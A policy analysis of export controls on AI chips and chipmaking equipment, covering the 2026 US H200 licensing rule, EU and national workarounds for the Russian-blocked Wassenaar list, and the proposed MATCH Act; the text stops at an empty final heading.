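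The emergency clause is less certain. In 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Tension over Taiwan might meet that description, but technological rivalry alone probably would not. The US government rejects such review and holds that each state judges its own security. China may never get a final answer, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 and a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

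### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

US policy on chips for China changed several times in 2025. In April BIS told Nvidia it needed a licence even for the H20, which is below the thresholds. By August the government had agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that the much more powerful H200 and AMD's MI325X could also be sold to China, for what JD Supra, a legal publisher, describes as a 25% fee.

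The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chips still need a licence, but the bureau had previously reviewed these applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refused unless they saw an exceptional reason to approve.

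The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The B300, at 54,000 TPP, is far over the limit. The bandwidth test partly makes up for TPP not measuring memory.

Several conditions protect American customers. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. For each model, the total performance of chips exported to China and Macau may not exceed half that of chips shipped to US customers since its launch. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

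Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no barred user will get remote access. It must describe the buyer's security measures and how the buyer checks its customers, and list any intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that no one will pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

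These checks resemble ordinary Wassenaar licensing more than a countrywide refusal does, because officials consider a particular buyer and use. But they rely heavily on information from the buyer, some of which BIS promises to verify. An independent US laboratory must also test chips from each shipment, though it may test only a sample. The tests can confirm how fast a chip is but not who will use it.

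The rule applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes denial for direct shipments from there to China, as it does for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. An H200 for a Chinese customer therefore has to go through the United States, where it incurs a 25% tariff on entry. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. This route probably has a legal purpose too, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

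Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a BIS press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS still gives technological superiority as its goal. In 2022 it pursued that goal by blocking sales of H100-class chips to China, and in 2026 it decided that allowing some sales would serve the goal better. The military uses it described in 2022 remain, and the H200 is better suited to them than the H100.

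### From US approval to Chinese import

Export licences are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the H200 and MI325X applications. According to its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The rest may include pending applications as well as refusals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives figures for the main buyers, which the table combines with their subsidiaries' figures.

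| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this was "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. His criticism is reasonable, but the Pentagon's list does not itself prohibit exports, and BIS uses a separate definition of a military user. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their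 licences. It also reports that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, which suggests that the rating was of little use to officials. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

Deliveries lagged behind approvals. The committee's records, dated 11 May, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August.

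By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology and requires its own permission for H200 imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models.

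AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, citing two unnamed people. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, which would be only $4,000 per chip if it covered all of them. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China, or roughly $35,000 per chip. Either Nvidia recorded many of the sales in another period or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

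In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Chinese demand continued. By the end of October the price of an eight-chip H200 server on the unofficial market had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the US export rules.

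## How have members added controls since Russia began blocking the list?

Since 2022, Wassenaar members have added most of their new chip controls through their own laws, because Russia can block additions to the common list. Governments that agree with one another write similar entries into their national lists, usually within a year or two. In November 2025 the EU added a set of these entries, including one for AI chips, to the list that binds all 27 of its countries. EU law describes them as commitments that EU countries accepted within Wassenaar, but they are not on the Wassenaar list.

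### What Russia has blocked

The Arrangement kept working after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. At that year's Plenary, members confirmed earlier controls on sub-orbital craft and digital investigation tools and updated their advice on licensing the most sensitive items, according to the Arrangement's statement. Members also approved modest changes at the 2024 and 2025 Plenaries. Several members introduced national controls on quantum computers, AI chips and the latest chipmaking equipment in the same years, but the members have not adopted such controls jointly.

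SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that in 2023 the three export control regimes that include Russia had trouble agreeing even on chairs and plenary statements. It distinguishes them from the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons and does not include Russia. The Australia Group also decides by consensus, so the comparison suggests that the main obstacle is Russia rather than the consensus rule alone.

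New members also need unanimous approval. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, which relies partly on reporting by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reports that Serbia is waiting to join too. Other members cannot easily remove Russia, because the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure and Russia would have to agree to its own removal. According to an analysis quoted by the export-control trade journal WorldECR (2024), Russia values its seat for the international status and the chance to veto proposals that could harm it.

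Members keep their deliberations confidential, so no public record shows who objected to what. The best official evidence is the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025), which says the regimes made few changes in 2024 "as a result of the behaviour of Russia". Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's briefing, says more directly that Russia has used its veto since 2022 to block updates. Neither document identifies a proposal that Russia refused.

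Officials in several countries seem to have worked from shared drafts that would fit straight into the Wassenaar list. The EU's new entries continue Wassenaar's numbering. Wassenaar's entry for integrated circuits, 3.A.1.a, stops at item 14, and the EU's 3A501.a begins at item 15, with AI chips at item 16. Wassenaar's entry for chipmaking equipment ends at the letter j, and the EU's adds k to n. A British entry of 2024 for chips that work at extremely low temperatures also has nearly the same wording as the EU's entry of 2025.

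So some member probably proposed an entry for AI chips, but it is less certain that Russia refused it. Adding an item could take three years even before the war, and other members may have had their own doubts, which a Russian veto would have spared them from voicing.

### From national lists to an EU list

EU law lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. According to Hogan Lovells, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden have used this power for emerging technologies. France, for example, introduced controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February 2024, according to CSIS.

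Separate lists work badly in a single market. If France controls a quantum computer and Portugal does not, the machine can usually move from France to Portugal without a licence, and a Portuguese company can then export it. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the EU's partial remedy. The Commission publishes the national lists, and any other member state may then require a licence for an item on them. But each state has to choose to do so, and exporters have to follow several lists that describe similar goods in different words.

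On 24 January 2024 the European Commission published a White Paper on export controls. It proposed uniform EU controls on items that the international regimes could not add to their lists because some members blocked them. It also proposed a forum where senior officials could discuss export controls, better coordination of national lists, and an earlier review of the EU's dual-use regulation.

EU member states seemed at first to expect a new law. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported in May that ministers wanted "further analysis" of an act for "temporarily introducing new items" to the EU list. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed their commitment and called for the EU to move towards a single set of controls. The member states would have had to negotiate a new law with the European Parliament,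 which can easily take more than a year.

In the end the Commission used a power it already had. On 23 May 2025 the member states told it that they had all accepted further commitments. The Commission sent its draft to Parliament and the Council in early June, consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and neither did. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day, less than six months after the member states' notice.

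### The legal device in the third recital

A delegated regulation is a measure the Commission adopts alone, within limits Parliament and the Council set in an earlier law. Under Article 17 of the dual-use regulation, the Commission may change the list of controlled items only in line with obligations and commitments that member states "have accepted as members" of the international regimes, or under treaties. Until 2025, this meant copying what the regimes decided.

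The third recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that give a regulation's reasons, supplies a different basis. According to the European Commission, the member states "have all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments" to control additional items. The argument depends on the difference between a decision of the Arrangement, which Russia can block, and a commitment that 26 other members can make to one another without Russia's agreement. The memorandum says explicitly that the Commission's power extends to commitments that Wassenaar has not yet added to its list.

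This reading fits the wording of Article 17, which does not mention decisions by the regimes, but it stretches the article's purpose. If any promise among EU governments counts once they call it a Wassenaar commitment, Article 17 no longer restricts much. The recital is also not quite accurate, because Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted anything as a member. An exporter who lost a sale could raise these points in court, but the Commission would have a fairly good answer, because all 27 governments agreed and Parliament had its chance to object.

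The EU already uses this method routinely. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists seven delegated regulations up to December 2025. In it, the Commission asks that its power to adopt them, granted for five years from September 2021, be extended for another five. According to The Brussels Times, the update that the Commission announced in September 2026 again included additional commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar.

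The new entries make up most of the 500 series. They cover AI chips, quantum computers and their cooling systems, some electron microscopes, and technology for making gate-all-around transistors. The series also includes chipmaking equipment. For DUV machines, 3B501 replaces the factor of 0.35 in Wassenaar's formula with 0.25, which brings the best of them under the limit of 45 nanometres. Those machines are controlled if they also align successive patterns very precisely.

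### Which AI chips the EU entry covers

The EU entry for AI chips, 3A501.a.16, covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of "6 000 or more". The EU calculates TPP the same way the United States does.

The entry clearly covers the leading AI chips, but its threshold is higher than the main American one of 4,800, and several chips fall between the two. The TPP figures in the table are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

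| Nvidia chip or card | TPP | Meets US entry 3A090? | Meets EU entry 3A501.a.16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | No | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | Yes | No |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | Yes | No |
| L40S | 5,864 | Yes | No |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | Yes | Yes |
| B300 | 54,000 | Yes | Yes |

The A100 is a difficult case because the regulation's technical notes contain an arithmetical mistake. They give two examples of speeds at which a chip reaches the threshold of 6,000: 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is correct, and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which should be 375 trillion because 300 × 16 is only 4,800. The American rule gives the same 16-bit example for its own threshold of 4,800, so the drafters probably copied it without changing it. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the entry covers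 it according to the example but not according to the formula. The formula should prevail, but an exporter of A100s would be wise to ask the licensing authority.

The EU entry is simpler than the American one in two other ways. It has no test for performance density, so a manufacturer could in principle avoid it by dividing a powerful chip into several smaller ones. It also makes no exception for chips designed for uses other than data centres, so it covers the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card.

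A companion entry, 4A507, covers complete machines. AFM, a Spanish association of machine-tool makers, summarises it as "computers, electronic assemblies, and components containing one or more integrated circuits" that meet 3A501.a.16. The entry has no speed threshold of its own, so a single H100 is enough to bring a computer under it. A server with eight B300s therefore needs a licence to leave the EU, even though Wassenaar's computer entry doesn't cover it because its 64-bit speed is too low. A server with eight A100s probably doesn't need a licence, because none of its chips reaches 6,000 and together they score about 47 on Wassenaar's measure of 64-bit speed, below the threshold of 70.

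Finland had a similar control before the EU did. Its 2024 national entry, 3A901.c, uses the same threshold of 6,000 but also counts analogue processors, and it names graphics processors and tensor processors as examples. The Finnish foreign ministry's *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* confirms that both entries cover chips for AI calculations, and warns exporters that their wording differs. Finland has kept its entry, which appears with the Spanish and Dutch lists in the compilation the Commission published in July 2026, so other member states may apply it too.

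All these figures come from the 2025 text. AEB describes a November 2026 update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which may have changed them, so an exporter whose chip fell just outside the 2025 entry should check the new one.

### Moving an AI server from Frankfurt

A cloud company needs no licence to move a server with eight B300s from its data centre in Frankfurt to Paris. According to the Commission's 2026 report, only items in Annex IV, a short list of particularly sensitive goods, require permission to move between EU countries. AI chips are not on that list. The company must state in the sales documents that the server is subject to controls if it leaves the EU. German officials can also require a licence if the company knows that the server will go on from Paris to a country outside the EU, such as Malaysia, without further work on it.

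The company needs permission to send a server to Tokyo because the server leaves the EU, but the EU has already given that permission. Union General Export Authorisation EU001 covers exports of most listed dual-use items to close partners: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. It mostly excludes items such as nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and missile parts, so an AI server appears to qualify. The company notifies the German authorities that it is using EU001, keeps records and ships the server. It may not use EU001 if it knows, or officials have warned it, that the server may be used in a weapons programme.

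South Korea belongs to Wassenaar but is not in the group. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, reports that QuIC, a European association of quantum technology companies, has asked the EU to add South Korea. QuIC gave no data on how long licences take, so it is hard to tell how much the change would help. Adding South Korea would probably be easier politically than adding India or Taiwan.

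The company has to apply for a licence to export to South Korea, Taiwan, India, Malaysia or the Gulf states. An individual licence covers one exporter and one buyer, while a global licence can cover several buyers or countries. EU law also offers a licence for large projects, which can last up to four years and seems to suit a data centre that receives servers in stages.

The German authorities would decide, not the Commission. They must first check whether another EU country has refused an essentially identical sale and, if so, consult that country before approving the new one. This is stricter than Wassenaar's procedure, under which a member may approve the sale and report it afterwards. But Germany can still approve the sale after the consultation, so licensing policy can differ between EU countries even though they use the same control list.

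Older servers can also need a licence if the exporter has concerns about the buyer. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records that Flanders and Wallonia, which license exports in Belgium, require one for unlisted items when the exporter suspects certain weapons-related or military uses. A Belgian company selling A100s to a buyer with a military address might therefore need a licence even though the chips fall below the threshold of 6,000.

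If both EU and US law apply to the server, the company needs a licence or an exception under each.

### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada

Britain has its own control list, so it did not need a mechanism like the EU's. In March 2024 the government announced controls that Wassenaar had not adopted, covering quantum computers, semiconductor technology and other items. *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* sets out one of the new entries, PL9013, which forbids unlicensed exports of the listed electronics "to any destination". Even exports to France or the United States therefore needed permission, though general licences can provide it for close allies.

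The next changes concern AI more directly. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) describes updates on chipmaking equipment and "advanced computing technologies", which it attributes to Britain's wider international commitments and lists separately from the changes that Wassenaar agreed in 2025. The updated notice, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), gives 1 December 2026 as the start date. The same regulations withdraw Britain's inherited version of EU001 because a British general licence now serves the same purpose. Companies that already use the old authorisation can continue until April 2027, and exporters in Northern Ireland stay under the EU's authorisation.

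Japan controls exports through an order that its government can amend without waiting for an international regime. The aim, as quoted by CSIS, is to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Japan added controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. In September 2024 it added quantum computers, certain electron microscopes, low-temperature chips and gate-all-around technology, nearly the same group that Britain had chosen six months earlier.

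Canada followed in July 2024 with a new item, 5506, for quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology. Like the British and Japanese additions that year, it mainly covered quantum technology and technology for making future chips. Controls on AI chips came later and less evenly, led by Finland and then the EU.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act tied its control list closely to the international regimes, which made it hard to add controls that most members of a regime supported but one refused. South Korea amended the law in 2024 so that the trade ministry could also base controls on comparable coordination among countries. Because of the delay, South Korea missed the first round of an American exemption for countries with matching controls.

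### Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan's list of strategic high-tech commodities closely follows the EU's dual-use list, including its codes. Taiwan therefore used to adopt Wassenaar's decisions through the EU list. The EU list now includes the 500 series, controls that Wassenaar never approved, so copying it in full would bring those into Taiwan's list too. In 2025 Taiwan's government proposed adding 18 items, including quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment.

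Taiwan's export controls matter a great deal for AI because most AI chips are made there. An EU licence requirement covers only the relatively few AI servers that leave Europe, while the same entry in Taiwan's law would cover servers when they are first exported. Taiwan can also restrict sales to named buyers, and in June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to the list of entities that exporters need a licence to supply.

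Singapore's government distinguishes between multilateral and unilateral export controls, and the 500 series doesn't fit clearly into either category. In February 2025, after reports that buyers had diverted Nvidia chips through Singapore, a minister told parliament that the country enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral ones. He added that Singapore expected companies there to take account of foreign rules that affect them. A control that 27 EU countries, Britain and Japan share isn't unilateral, but it isn't a decision of an international regime either, so Singapore could reasonably treat enforcing it as optional.

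### The American exception for countries with matching controls

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around technology and certain 3D printers to the US list, and required a licence to send them to almost every country, including allies. It also created License Exception IEC (Implemented Export Controls), which exporters may use instead of applying for a licence if the destination has adopted an equivalent control. This gave other governments a reason to adopt the same controls.

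BIS keeps a table on its website showing which countries are eligible for each item. A country may qualify for quantum computers but not for gate-all-around technology. An exporter finds the item's code, checks that the table lists the destination for that code, and confirms that no other restriction applies, such as a ban on the buyer. IBM, for example, works with the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus on gate-all-around chips, and can share the technology without a licence if the table lists Japan for it. The exception also covers shipments between eligible countries.

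The first table included Britain, Japan, Canada and France, each for particular items. South Korea was not on it, and its trade ministry said it would try to qualify. Controls spread faster this way than by consensus among 42 states, because each country can join when its law is ready and no country can block another. But BIS alone decides whether a foreign control is equivalent, and it can remove a country from the table, whereas every Wassenaar member has a vote.

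License Exception IEC does not cover AI chips under 3A090, so a country that copies the EU's entry for AI chips gains no exemption from American licence requirements when it imports them. Those requirements depend on separate rules about destinations and buyers. BIS could create a similar exception for AI chips, which would give countries that want data centres a strong incentive to adopt matching controls. So far it has used IEC mainly for technologies that allies supply as well as buy.

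### A smaller chip regime

These measures amount to what CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one", in which most members act together without Russia. Some people want to formalise this cooperation. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce Department official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a new regime of close allies that could control technology for reasons beyond weapons, including human rights. A version for chips would need only a few members, because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany supply most of what an advanced AI chip factory cannot easily get elsewhere.

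A group of that size could agree faster and share information that members would withhold from a committee that includes Russia. It could also include Taiwan, which matters more to the chip trade than most of Wassenaar's 42 states. Many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but the World Trade Organization admitted it as a "separate customs territory", and a chip regime could do something similar. Formal membership would help most with licensing, since a small regime could restore CoCom's rule against approving exports that another member has refused.

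The smaller group would lack Wassenaar's broad membership. India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa have agreed to control what is on the Wassenaar list, but they would have no such commitment to a group that excluded them. Non-members copy the list partly because it does not look like one side's embargo, and Singapore's distinction between multilateral and unilateral controls shows how much this can matter. The loss would be modest if Wassenaar continued alongside the new group, dealing mainly with arms and older technologies, but serious if members stopped using Wassenaar, because Russia would then have less reason to control its own exports.

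American dominance is a harder problem. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026), from 30 November, reports that the EU is resisting American attempts to make Europe adopt chip restrictions on China. A regime with real votes might help, because the US government would have to persuade its partners before the rules changed. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* describes a similar benefit of the common EU list, which is meant to keep individual countries from facing outside pressure alone, as the Netherlands did over ASML. But partners' votes matter less if the United States can apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule whenever it loses.

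Partners would also have to trust American policy to last. A government that had matched the strict US policy of 2022 on AI chips for China would have made its own companies give up business. BIS then started approving large sales of the chips in December 2025, relaxing the policy for Nvidia and AMD. A serious regime would have to bind the United States when it loosens controls as well as when it tightens them, and neither Congress nor the White House seems likely to accept that.

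The costs would also be unequal among members. A rule on lithography mostly affects one Dutch company, while a country without chip exporters can support it at no cost. China can retaliate against whichever member depends most on its minerals or its market. A rule against undercutting would stop one member's companies from taking another's lost sales, but it would not replace the lost income. South Korea might have the most to lose, because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China and need foreign equipment to keep those factories up to date.

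## How do equipment controls affect where AI chips are made?

Equipment controls keep Chinese factories from making the most advanced AI chips and limit how many older ones they can make. The controls have had much less influence on whether chipmakers build in Taiwan, Arizona, Japan or Europe. Chipmakers can get the machines in all of those places, so they choose mainly based on subsidies, customers and staff. The control on EUV machines comes from the Wassenaar list, but most of the other important rules are American, Dutch or Japanese. The main dispute in December 2026 is over the MATCH Act, a US bill that would push the Netherlands and Japan to follow American policy on China.

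### Five companies and three governments

Five companies make most of the machines in an advanced chip factory. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes about nine in ten of the machines that spread the light-sensitive coating on wafers and develop it after exposure. The other three companies are in California. Applied Materials is strongest in machines that deposit thin films, Lam Research in etching and KLA in finding defects. A factory needs all of these steps, so the US, Dutch and Japanese governments can each delay an advanced factory by refusing export licences.

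ASML has no rival in EUV machines, but Lam competes in etching with Tokyo Electron and with AMEC, a Chinese company. If only the United States restricts sales to China, Tokyo Electron may get Lam's orders. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, this is why the United States needed matching commitments from Japan and the Netherlands to restrict China effectively.

Governments keep some of this leverage after a sale. Chipmaking machines need new parts, software updates and regular adjustment, often by the manufacturer's own engineers. A government can restrict this support to make an exported machine harder to keep running, though it can't recall the machine.

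### What a factory can make with DUV and EUV

The best immersion DUV machines, which have water between the lens and the wafer, can print lines as narrow as about 38 nanometres in a single exposure, so a pattern of lines and gaps repeats every 76 nanometres. The densest wiring repeats about every 40 nanometres in TSMC's 7-nanometre process and about every 28 in its 5-nanometre process. The process names are marketing labels and no longer describe any part of the chip. To print such dense patterns with DUV, a factory splits them between several masks and exposes and etches the wafer several times. An EUV machine can print most of them in one exposure.

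TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and Nvidia's A100 is made with that process. The H100 is made with the next generation of TSMC's technology, which uses EUV for the densest layers. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines but reached roughly the 7-nanometre level with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. This was discovered in August 2023, when buyers got hold of a Huawei phone containing one of the chips. SMIC uses similar methods to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that another Huawei phone used a newer SMIC process, which is denser than the previous one but still behind TSMC's 5-nanometre chips.

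DUV doesn't set a hard limit on what China can make, but it makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce. Suppose a chip has 20 dense layers and each exposure and etch ruins 0.5% of the chips. With one exposure per layer, about 90% survive. With four per layer, there are 80 exposures, about 67% survive, and the factory needs many more machine-hours. Losses are greatest for large chips, because a single defect ruins more silicon. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, so a factory that loses half of them gets about 30 from each wafer.

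### How the controls grew

The Dutch government imposed the first restriction in 2019 without a new rule, by refusing to renew ASML's EUV licence. The much broader American rules of 7 October 2022 require a licence to send certain machines anywhere in China, or to send any item under US export law, even an ordinary valve, to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. BIS defined advanced chips as processors with three-dimensional transistors (roughly the 16-nanometre generation and later), working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

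The same rules bar American citizens, permanent residents and companies from supporting those factories, even when the machine is entirely foreign. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and US toolmakers pulled engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory.

In 2023, after negotiations with Washington, Japan and the Netherlands also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. Their rules are based on the type of machine rather than the factory where it will be used, and they restrict servicing less than the US rules do.

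| In force | Government | What the rule covers | Servicing and spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Certain advanced machines for China; all US-controlled items for advanced Chinese factories | Parts need a licence; Americans may not service machines in those factories without one |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment: 11 for depositing films, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for heating, 1 for inspection | Related technology needs a licence; no general limit on servicing |
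| September 2023 | Netherlands | The most precise immersion DUV machines and some deposition machines | Software and technology for maintaining them need a licence |
| November 2023 | United States | More machines, including older immersion DUV models for advanced Chinese factories | As in 2022 |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same older immersion DUV models, for all buyers outside the EU | ASML also needs licences for parts and software updates |
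| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of equipment, including some made abroad | Parts need a licence, but Dutch and Japanese exports are largely exempt from the rules on foreign-made goods |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection machines | Related software and technology need a licence |

The Dutch rules classify DUV machines by overlay, how closely a machine can align one pattern with the next. Overlay matters because a factory that exposes a layer four times must line up all four patterns. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, and the 2024 rule raised the limit to 2.4 nanometres, which brought in ASML's 1970i and 1980i. The EU has since adopted much of this approach in its 500 series.

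Chinese companies used the time between these steps to stockpile. From November 2023 the United States required licences for the older DUV machines if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. But a factory that made only older chips could still buy them freely, and the same machines can make both older and advanced chips. Chen and Tozzi, writing in *Just Security* in July 2026, argue that Chinese factories now use these machines to make advanced chips through repeated exposures. They also argue that the machines were in effect unlicensed until September 2024, which is slightly too strong given the November 2023 rule.

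Supporters of tighter controls object to the American exemption for allies. McGuire (2025), the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, told Congress that the United States should suspend the exemption until allies fully match its restrictions. He thinks the exemption creates some of the largest gaps in the equipment controls.

### The MATCH Act

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would write McGuire's approach into law. Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues introduced it in the US House on 2 April. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect as America's. The US government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After the deadline, it would have to apply its own controls to the exports of any ally that had not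 complied.

The bill covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", which would end the distinction the Dutch rules depend on. It also covers machines for very cold etching, which flash memory makers use, and for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in the stacked memory beside an AI processor. The countrywide ban exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's. The bill would also restrict sales and servicing at every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC or the memory maker CXMT, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Baumgartner's office.

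Under the bill, servicing includes almost anything an equipment maker does for a customer after delivery, such as installation, repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. The original version would require US officials to refuse permission for all of it at the listed factories.

The bill's claim of jurisdiction is just as broad. Under its usual rules, the United States controls a foreign product only if American content makes up enough of its value or it depends on American technology in specified ways. The bill would allow control over a machine that has any controlled American content, or that contains a chip presumed to have been made with American tools or software. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so a Dutch lithography machine could come under US law because of one small processor.

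On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version by 36 votes to 8. That *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days, with a possible extension of 60. News reports in November still gave the original bill's figure of 150 days. The amendment requires officials to identify "key chokepoint" equipment that China can't make in comparable quality and quantity, instead of listing DUV machines in the law. Most refusals become presumptions of denial, so officials could make exceptions.

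### The Dutch objection

The Dutch government publicly rejected the bill in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who told Politico that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners". The government holds that each country decides on its own exports, and it would rather keep judging sales case by case than refuse a whole category. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma promised to do everything they could to stop the bill.

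The Netherlands and the United States disagree more about how often to refuse export licences than about which machines are sensitive. The Netherlands is defending the right to make its own licensing decisions, which Wassenaar leaves to every member. It has a good case, because it has already controlled the machines in question under its own law, at some cost to its largest technology company. The United States replies that a Dutch licence requirement achieves little if Dutch officials approve the sales.

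China accounted for about a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In the same article, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. That seems too high for servicing alone, because servicing and upgrades worldwide bring in only about a quarter of ASML's revenue. The estimate probably includes lost machine sales.

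ASML could also break one country's law by obeying another's. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let its government forbid companies operating there from complying with foreign extraterritorial rules it considers unjustified. Chen and Tozzi, who support the MATCH Act, acknowledge the problem but argue that it would disappear if the Netherlands adopted the controls as its own, since no American rule would then apply to ASML's Dutch exports. But China could still retaliate against the Netherlands, as the Dutch government fears.

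### Where the bill stands

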